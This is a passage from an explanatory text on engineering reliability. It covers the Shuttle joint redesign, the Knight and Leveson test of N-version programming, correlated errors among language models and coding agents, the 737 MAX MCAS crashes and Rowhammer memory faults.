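NASA did not fly the Shuttle again until September 1988. By then, Thiokol had added a metal lip to the tang. The lip hooked over the inner leg of the clevis, stopped the tang and the leg from spreading apart, and held a third O-ring. Interlocking rubber insulation replaced the putty, and electric heaters kept the joint warm.

The lip dealt with joint rotation directly. Eleven years earlier, Ray had recommended redesigning the tang, and in August 1985 Thiokol gave NASA 43 possible designs for the field joint. Thiokol's engineers expected some of the long-term solutions to take several years, and NASA planned to keep flying in the meantime. The new joint took 32 months, during which the fleet was grounded.

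The Shuttle flew 110 more times before it retired in 2011, and no field joint caused another accident. By the 3/*T* rule, those flights alone show only that such accidents occurred at a rate below about 1 in 37 flights. The stronger evidence for the repair is mechanical, because the rings no longer had to seal a gap that opened faster than cold rubber could move.

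## Voting among faulty programs: the Knight and Leveson experiment

The Shuttle's second O-ring was a poor backup because the same cold and the same movement of the steel affected both rings. In 1956, John von Neumann showed that majority voting can make a machine far more reliable than its parts, provided that the parts fail rarely and, unlike the two rings, independently of one another. Computer scientists later applied voting to separately written programs, hoping to mask mistakes that nobody had found. An experiment in the 1980s showed that such programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Researchers have since found the same tendency in language models, the systems behind chatbots.

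### How a majority vote masks failures

Suppose three machines do the same job and each fails with probability *p*. A majority vote fails if exactly two machines fail, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three do, which has probability *p*³. Adding these gives:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each machine fails 1 time in 100, the vote fails with probability 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, or about 1 time in 3,400. Voting doesn't help if each machine fails half the time, and it makes failure more likely if they fail more often.

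The voter can fail too. Von Neumann proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of wires and using many voters along it, so that no single voter's failure mattered. With good enough components, he could make errors as rare as he liked by using larger bundles.

Copies of one program all contain the same mistakes, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed. To address this problem, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis had proposed N-version programming in 1978. In this method, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. The method's "fundamental conjecture", as Avižienis called it, was that teams working independently would be unlikely to make similar errors. He also suggested that the versions might need less testing, which would offset the cost of writing several.

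By the mid-1980s the method was already in use. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways used a similar arrangement around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the signals red.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes 27 programs, each written by a different student, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. The students worked alone from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.

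The task came from an aerospace company. Each program read a set of radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It produced 241 true-or-false results, and a difference in any one of them from a heavily tested reference program counted as a failure.

To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program had its own set, because a common set would have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs, which they estimated to equal about 20 years of real use.

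The programs were reliable. Six never failed, 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or about 1 percent. On average, a program failed on about 700 inputs.

Even independent programs will sometimes fail together by chance, so Knight and Leveson calculated how often this should happen. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that no program fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ). They also calculated the chance of exactly one failure, then subtracted both from 1 to get the chance of two or more. The programs' failure rates imply about 126 such inputs in a million, but Knight and Leveson observed 1,255.

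To test whether chance could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson divided it by the standard deviation expected if the programs failed independently. The result was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their failure rates would imply less than one such input in a million. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine, on the opposite side of the country, failed on all of them too.

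Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them occurred in two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not after a computer rounds the numbers. Several students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for any of the shared faults. Experience did not prevent them, since the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

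### The critics and the reply

Avižienis and some of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested their own "casual programming process" and not N-version programming. They argued that the student programmers had followed no common development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. They pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams had produced very few identical faults.

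Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates. The six-team experiment counted identical faults but did not test how often the programs failed together, and different faults can cause failures on the same input. Several coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's own experiment came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs, which they examined with Susan Brilliant in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). In the reply, they also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed so many algorithms that the six designs were practically the same.

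The strongest part of Knight and Leveson's reply is that another group repeated their result. Four universities had written 20 programs for NASA using a method close to UCLA's, and a group led by NASA's David Eckhardt analysed their failures in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, this group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics had no controlled comparison showing that a stricter process reduces coincident failures.

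A stronger objection from the critics was that Knight and Leveson should not have counted cases where the programs gave different wrong answers, because an N-version system gives a wrong output only if the majority fail in the same way. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no output has also failed. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, which have to keep working. But a railway can stop its trains when two programs disagree, so detecting a disagreement is a success there. Two programs that only have to detect each other's errors need less diversity than three that have to outvote an error.

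Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had tested only one small problem, using mostly inexperienced programmers. They did not claim that the result applied to all software or that voting was useless.

In Knight and Leveson's own data, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate almost 20-fold, from about 700 per million inputs for one program to about 40 across all possible groups of three. If the 27 programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once per million inputs, so its actual failure rate was more than 30 times the predicted rate. For the NASA programs, voting cut the average failure rate from 6,000 to 200 per million.

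This matters most where designers need extreme reliability, such as Boeing's limit of one fire in a billion flight hours for the 787 battery. By the 3/*T* rule, confirming that a pair of programs meets such a limit would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli therefore concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

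### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Their model starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. A random version fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs.
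2. On one particular input *x*, two separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
3. Over all inputs, both fail with probability E[θ²], which equals (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is what plain multiplication predicts. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. It is never negative, so in this model two versions fail together at least as often as multiplication predicts, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

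For example, suppose that 1 percent of inputs defeat a random version one time in ten and that the rest never do.

- One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- Multiplication predicts that two fail together with probability 0.001² = 0.000001.
- They actually fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times higher.

A vote among three versions fails with probability 3E[θ²] − 2E[θ³], or 0.00028 here. This makes the vote only about 3.6 times more reliable than a single version, whereas it would be about 330 times more reliable if the versions failed independently. Harsh conditions had the same effect on the two pumps in the first section as hard inputs have on the versions here.

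The Knight and Leveson data fit this pattern. An average pair of their programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, roughly 36 times as many as multiplying their individual failure rates would give.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions written by different methods. If method A finds different inputs hard from method B, the variance gives way to the covariance between the two difficulties:

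E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Covariance can be negative, so two versions can fail together less often than independent versions would if each method handles well the inputs on which the other tends to fail. This is a good reason to choose the differences between versions deliberately. Keeping the teams apart prevents copying but does not make the hard inputs easier.

### The same mistakes in language models

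Language models have made redundancy easy. A user can put one question to ten models and take the most common answer, or ask one model to check another's work. Voting looks attractive because nobody can repair a model's errors one by one in advance, just as nobody can repair a software fault that hasn't been discovered. The models also come from competing companies, which might seem to guarantee that their errors are somewhat independent.

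Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and measured how often the two had given the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
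| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company were more alike. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and designs. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but be less useful for catching each other's.

Random guessing underestimates how often models would independently choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models seem to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible reason why models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same confident wrong answers. It found only 12 such cases, too few to be statistically significant.

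For voting, what matters is how much information the extra models add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 items, and the correct answer to each was the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of *k* models have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

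*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine models whose errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. As more models are added, this number approaches 1/φ, so even a thousand such models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would be less than one. The vote was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent if the errors had been independent.

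Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. Grouping the items by how much people disagreed explained only 7 to 14 percent of the shortfall. But an item that people agree on can still be hard for language models, so the Eckhardt and Lee effect may account for much more of the shortfall.

Other panels gave similar figures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. Even two copies of a model that differed only in their random training seed did not make identical errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product data for online shops and found that 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more closely correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than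 adding a new prompt.

It is less clear whether a panel is better than its best member. The *SynthAVE* panel beat every individual judge, but Kohli's roughly tied with its best model on one dataset and lost to it on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent and the best model scored 90.5, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. But users need questions with known answers to identify the best model, and when they have none, a vote still protects them against choosing a bad one.

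### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Language models can write programs cheaply, which has revived interest in N-version programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original interceptor specification to coding agents, language models with tools for writing and running code. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

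On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs had the same geometric fault. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence for the method. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

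Voting did little against the shared fault. The published counts suggest that about 18 of the programs failed on the same 419 inputs. On each of those inputs, a randomly chosen program would fail with probability 18/48, or 0.375, and a vote among three would reduce that only to about 0.31. This is the least favourable case in the Eckhardt and Lee model, where some inputs are so hard that voting barely helps. A vote still removes the isolated mistakes of individual programs, but testing takes less effort and could have found a program that fails 1 time in 100.

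Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, with twelve models writing programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43 percent of that expected gain and groups of five 44 percent, but groups of three from the same model achieved only 27 percent. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all.

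No combination of models beat the best single model. Failures also coincided more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest values the problem allowed, where a backup is most needed. The models tested were not the most capable available, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer ones.

Users who want redundancy therefore need to choose models that fail on different inputs, but the maker's name is a poor guide to which models do. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, proposed comparing the models' ordinary writing. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much better each pair's answers compressed together than separately, which shows how many patterns the two sets share. They then tested the models on ten unrelated sets of questions.

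Pairs whose writing had less in common shared fewer errors. After correcting for chance and for tempting wrong answers, the measure of shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict fewer shared errors. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a panel chosen for differences in writing makes fewer mistakes.

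## Boeing 737 MAX: a compensating system that brought its own hazard

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to compensate for the way new engines changed the aircraft's handling. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it could not compare their readings to detect a false one. On 29 October 2018 in Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 in Ethiopia, a false reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed all 346 people on board, and regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months.

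### What the engines changed

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The aircraft sits low, so the MAX's larger, more efficient engines did not fit where the old ones had been, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward.

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. As a pilot raises the nose or tightens a turn, this angle grows and the wing produces more lift, until the air stops following its upper surface and the wing stalls. At high angles, the casings of the MAX's engines also produce lift. Because the engines sit far forward, this lift pushes the nose up, so the pilot doesn't have to pull as hard on the control column to raise it. Certification rules limit how much lighter this pull can get, since a pilot who feels less resistance could stall the aircraft by accident.

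MCAS made the pull heavier again by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally use the stabiliser for trim, setting it so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a constant push or pull on the column. The column moves the elevators, hinged panels along the stabiliser's rear edge. If the stabiliser moves far enough, the elevators can't overcome its effect.

After the crashes, the FAA invited NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to help it review how it had certified the flight controls. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the regulations had never accounted for using the stabiliser to change the feel of the column. The reviewers thought a formal FAA study of this new use would probably have identified the danger to the elevators.

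### What MCAS was for

Boeing presented MCAS as a way to make the MAX handle like the previous 737, which airline pilots already knew. According to Creedy's *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (2019), Indonesian investigators described its purpose in much the same way. But in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote of "aerodynamic instability in critical situations". If the committee is right, MCAS made up for an airframe that was unsafe without it, whereas Boeing's account implies that it mainly preserved a familiar feel.

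"Unstable" seems too strong a word for the 737 MAX without MCAS, but the FAA might not have certified the aircraft without the software, so it did more than save pilots from learning a new feel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that without MCAS the aircraft risked failing the handling rules at high speed. Boeing extended the software to low speeds during flight testing because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable. The reviewers could not rule out that MCAS and related systems amounted to stall protection, in which case their vulnerability to a single failure would not have met FAA guidance. However, they saw nothing unsafe when they flew high-speed turns in a simulator with MCAS off, and in January 2021 European regulators said that their own flight tests had shown the MAX to be stable without it.

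Boeing chose to keep the 737 airframe rather than change its wing or tail or design a new airliner, either of which would have cost more and taken longer. Keeping the 737 let Boeing amend an existing type certificate and offer airlines an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. In early 2016, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual.

### From one sensor to the tail

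A vane on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack. MCAS used the reading from only one vane and could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle was too high for the aircraft's speed, the computer turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second to lower the nose. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. A vane stuck at a high value could therefore trigger it repeatedly.

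Two cutout switches between the pilots disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. After that, the pilots had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

The first version of MCAS activated only at high speed and only when sensors also measured strong acceleration, as in a hard turn. Boeing dropped the acceleration condition when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because an aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without any unusual acceleration. It also let MCAS move the stabiliser further, because slower air exerts less force on the tail. The maximum movement in one activation is usually given as 0.6 degrees in the original version and 2.5 degrees at low speed in the final one.

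The larger limit made pilots' reactions much more important:

- A movement of 0.6 degrees takes 0.6 / 0.27 = 2.2 seconds.
- A movement of 2.5 degrees takes 2.5 / 0.27 = 9.3 seconds.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. A false activation would have stopped by itself before then under the old limit, but under the new one it would continue for another five seconds unless a pilot intervened.

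### How the safety assessment justified one sensor

Under aviation rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophic accident, however unlikely that failure is. Boeing rated the relevant MCAS failure one step lower, as hazardous, which allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor if the failure was rare enough. The limit on its probability was 1 in 10 million, the same as for a 787 battery venting without fire.

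Boeing met part of that target by counting how rarely the aircraft would be in the conditions where the failure was hazardous. It put the chance of that at 1 in 1,000, so the system itself had to achieve only

0.0000001 / 0.001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the figure of 1 in 1,000 came from guidance for choosing test flights and should not have been used in this calculation. Both crashes also began while the aircraft were climbing away from an airport, which is not a rare manoeuvre.

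The hazard rating also depended on the four-second response. In that time, the stabiliser would move 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. FAA guidance often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react, but the agency wrote it for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The reviewers found no studies to support these times. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cited a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

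The Joint Authorities Technical Review identified several other gaps in the analysis:

- Boeing judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, on the assumption that pilots would restore the trim each time.
- For the angle-of-attack sensors, engineers studied only the worst combination: no reading on one side and a false one on the other. They already considered this catastrophic, so they did not update the study after adding MCAS. As a result, they missed the danger of a single false reading.
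- The safety assessment stopped at Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

Certification rules made the sensors easy to overlook. For a modified aircraft, the rules covered the changes and whatever those changes affected. The sensors were unchanged from the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not cover them, even though they affected MCAS. The reviewers recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change".

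The FAA was poorly placed to notice these problems. It at first kept responsibility for approving MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office overseeing them had a staff of 45. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it, and they scattered its description across several documents. The reviewers believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

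Boeing's own instructions, much like the military order of precedence, put eliminating a hazard or protecting against it by design ahead of relying on the pilots, but its engineers relied on the pilots first for MCAS.

### Lion Air flight 610

The day before the Indonesian crash, a mechanic in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely.

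The captain recorded the airspeed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabiliser's movements or the crew's use of the switches. The next crew therefore took over an aircraft with the same faulty sensor and no record of how the previous crew had kept it under control.

On the morning of 29 October, the false reading set off several warnings at once. The captain's column shook to warn of a stall, and messages appeared because the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Once the pilots raised the flaps, MCAS became active and lowered the nose. The captain used the trim switches to raise it, and after a few seconds MCAS lowered it again. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this happened more than 20 times.

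The captain then handed control to the first officer, who used the trim switches too briefly to cancel each movement. The stabiliser moved further nose-down until pulling on the column could no longer hold the aircraft up. It crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

An alert comparing the two sensors might have helped mechanics find the fault. Boeing had intended the MAX to have one, but it did not work on most of the fleet because the software enabled it only on planes with an optional display.

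Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure that included the cutout switches. The Ethiopian pilots used the switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying fast, and they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored electric power, and MCAS lowered the nose for the fourth time in the flight. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The force needed to turn the wheel rises with speed and mistrim, but the engineering simulator that the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried at Boeing did not reproduce that force.

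### Design, maintenance and crew

Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). They criticised the reliance on one sensor and found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction.

Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS activation as the probable cause, Flightradar24 reported. American and French investigators published separate objections. The French agency, BEA (2023), accepted the findings on MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

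The Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor's failure on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane. The NTSB also rejected as misleading the criticism that information about MCAS was missing, because Boeing had sent it to every operator of the MAX four months before the crash. But airlines did not have to give formal training with it, and reading a procedure does not prepare a pilot to carry it out amid several alarms at low altitude.

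National interests may have influenced both sides. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and the NTSB represents the country where Boeing builds its aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote its account, put most of the responsibility on Boeing and the FAA. It noted that both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on the type.

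The NTSB's argument matters for pilot training, but it is a weak defense of the design. Suppose a sensor falsely triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, an invented figure. To keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion flight hours, crews could fail to recover from at most one in 10,000 false activations. Three crews faced this failure on the two aircraft, and two of them crashed. Even if a better crew could have saved both flights, a safety assessment has to allow for the range of crews that airlines employ.

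### The failure analysis that MCAS needed

A safeguard needs its own failure analysis, as thorough as that for any other part that can cause the same harm. Engineers have to ask what happens if it does not act when needed, and also what happens if it acts when it should not. They have to repeat the analysis whenever they give the safeguard more power or a new purpose. For MCAS, the main cases were:

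| Failure | Assumption before certification | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS does not act when needed | Minor effect | Played no part in either crash |
| MCAS acts on a false reading | Pilots respond correctly within four seconds | Two of three crews lost control |
| MCAS acts repeatedly | No worse than acting once | More than 20 activations on the Lion Air flight, four on the Ethiopian one |
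| The same sensor sets off other alarms | Pilots respond as on earlier 737s | Several simultaneous warnings made the fault harder to recognise |

Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor but a false activation as potentially hazardous, so the safeguard could do more harm than the defect. Adding MCAS could still make sense, but only with strong protection against false activation. Since its loss was rated minor, a simple protection was to switch MCAS off whenever its input was in doubt.

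### The redesign and the 2026 sensor changes

FAA (2021), the agency's summary of its redesign review, lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS turns on only if the two sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the column. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, the computer disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and required its pilots to have simulator training, which Boeing had originally tried to avoid.

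With only two sensors, the computer can detect a disagreement but can't determine which reading is right. It can safely switch MCAS off because pilots can fly the plane without it. If both sensors gave the same false reading, for example because both had frozen, the comparison would not help, but the other two changes should still leave the pilots in control.

Further sensor changes are now reaching the fleet. On 20 October 2026, the FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, after requiring an enhanced angle-of-attack system, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). Newly certificated 737s must have the enhanced protection from October 2027, and airlines must update existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. The changes include a system to deal with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots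 to silence stall and overspeed warnings, so that they can stop an alarm caused by a bad sensor. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026, so most of the fleet will need the update.

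## Memory chips that lose data when neighbouring rows are read

Rowhammer is a defect in DRAM, the main memory of almost every computer. If a program activates one row of memory cells often enough in a short time, cells in nearby rows can lose their data, even though the program never accessed them. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every module made in 2012 or 2013.

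Unlike the components in the earlier cases, memory chips have to withstand deliberate attempts to make them fail. An attacker who changes the right bit can gain control of the whole machine. Memory designers can't count the rarity of dangerous conditions as a safeguard, the way Boeing did with MCAS, because anyone who can run a program on the computer can create those conditions.

### How one row disturbs another

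A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller, a circuit usually in the processor, makes the chip refresh every row at regular intervals. Refreshing a row restores its cells to full charge. The interval is 64 milliseconds in DDR3, the standard memory of 2014, and 32 milliseconds in DDR5, the current generation.

To read or write a row, the chip activates it by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Kim, Daly and colleagues found that switching this wire on and off repeatedly makes cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. Smaller cells are more vulnerable because they hold less charge and lie closer to their neighbours.

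Ordinary tests for leaky cells would miss most of the cells vulnerable to Rowhammer. The researchers identified about a million of the leakiest cells in each of three modules, and no more than 700 of them in any module were also vulnerable.

### Why the chips stayed in use

The weakness is in the silicon, so no software update can remove it from a chip already sold. Blocking off the vulnerable rows does not work either, because nearly every row in the worst modules contained at least one vulnerable cell.

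More frequent refreshing would protect the chips, but the worst module needed refreshing about eight times as often as normal. Kim, Daly and colleagues estimated that memory would then spend 11 to 35 percent of its time on refreshes, compared with 1.4 to 4.5 percent at the normal rate.

Manufacturers could improve the circuits in new chips, but the problem might return whenever they moved to smaller cells. Old modules also stay in service for a long time. Taneja and Qureshi (2026) note in *From Fleet to Lab* that large cloud companies have begun to reuse memory from retired servers, so today's DDR5 modules may still be running more than ten years from now.

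### Falling thresholds

The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations that flips a bit. Researchers measure it by activating either a single row or the two rows on either side of a victim row. When they activate two rows, they usually count each row's activations separately.

Kim, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting RowHammer*, used the second method on 1,580 chips with every protection they could disable turned off. The table gives their lowest results for older and newer chips of each type, along with figures from 2014 and 2026:

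| Memory | Rows activated | Threshold per row |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3, measured in 2014 | One | 139,000 |
| DDR3, measured in 2020 | Two | 69,200 (older), 22,400 (newer) |
| DDR4 | Two | 17,500 (older), 10,000 (newer) |
| LPDDR4, a low-power type | Two | 16,800 (older), 4,800 (newer) |
| DDR5, as reported in 2026 | Two | 5,000 to 12,000 |

Some papers, including *MOAT* (2024), give the fall as 139,000 to 4,800, which mixes the two methods. *MINT* (2024) lists them separately. In total activations, the fall was from 139,000 to 9,600, a factor of about 14.

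*MOAT* also predicted thresholds of a few hundred, which has not happened so far. According to Taneja and Qureshi, DDR5 thresholds have stayed within the range in the table, and the industry does not expect them to drop below a few thousand. *GPUHammer* (2025) found a similar minimum of about 12,300 for the memory of an A6000 graphics card.

### Error-correcting memory

Servers commonly use error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores eight extra bits with every 64 bits of data. The usual code can correct one flipped bit in a 64-bit word and detect two. If three or more flip, the error may go undetected.

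Kim, Daly and colleagues counted the flips in one badly affected module of 268 million words:

| Flipped bits in the word | Words found | Words expected if flips were independent | What ECC can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,709,721 | 9.7 million | Correct it |
| 2 | 181,856 | 182,000 | Detect it |
| 3 | 2,248 | 2,280 | May miss it |
| 4 | 18 | 21 | May miss it |

The third column shows the counts the Poisson formula predicts if the module's roughly 10 million flips were spread at random over its words. The observed counts match very closely, so these flips did not cluster. Unlike the failures that undermined redundancy in earlier cases, they were independent, but there were too many for ECC, which was designed for the occasional stray error.

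Microsoft has said that its Azure cloud uses ECC memory, backed by monitoring, and that ECC handles the types of Rowhammer error its tests produced. This protection is useful, but the tests give little evidence about other types of error. In *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, Google writes that current ECC schemes were not designed for security and cannot reliably detect Rowhammer errors. Some chips also have built-in ECC. According to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025), researchers at ETH Zürich stated after experiments on DDR5 in 2025 that built-in ECC did not stop Rowhammer either.

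### Trackers that look for suspicious rows

Chip makers' main response was target row refresh (TRR). A small tracker inside the chip checks for rows that a program is activating unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. This adds little overhead, because the chip does extra work only when the tracker flags a row.

A memory bank, one of the sections of a chip, has tens of thousands of rows, but the tracker has only a few counters, so its designers have to decide which patterns of activity it should look for. If an attacker finds a pattern that the counters miss, the tracker refreshes the wrong rows or none at all.

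Three research teams showed that this was a practical problem:

- In 2020, Pietro Frigo and colleagues tested 42 DDR4 modules in a study called TRRespass and flipped bits in 13 of them.
- In 2021, Patrick Jattke and colleagues announced the results of a study called Blacksmith, in which they flipped bits in all 40 of the DDR4 modules they tested.
- In 2025, researchers from ETH Zürich and Google tested 15 DDR5 modules with improved trackers. Their attack, Phoenix, worked on all 15, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, and could take full control of a computer in less than two minutes.

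The rise from 13 of 42 to 40 of 40 reflects better searching by the researchers, not a sharp decline in DDR4 within a year. The 29 modules that passed in 2020 had resisted only the patterns tried on them, which was weak evidence that they would resist others. Keeping the trackers' designs secret gave manufacturers little protection, because both DDR4 teams used automated searches that did not require knowledge of the design.

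The 2025 result is narrower because all 15 modules came from SK Hynix and the team used only one processor platform, AMD's Zen 4 (Tom's Hardware, *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*). The result does not show how other manufacturers' DDR5 would have fared.

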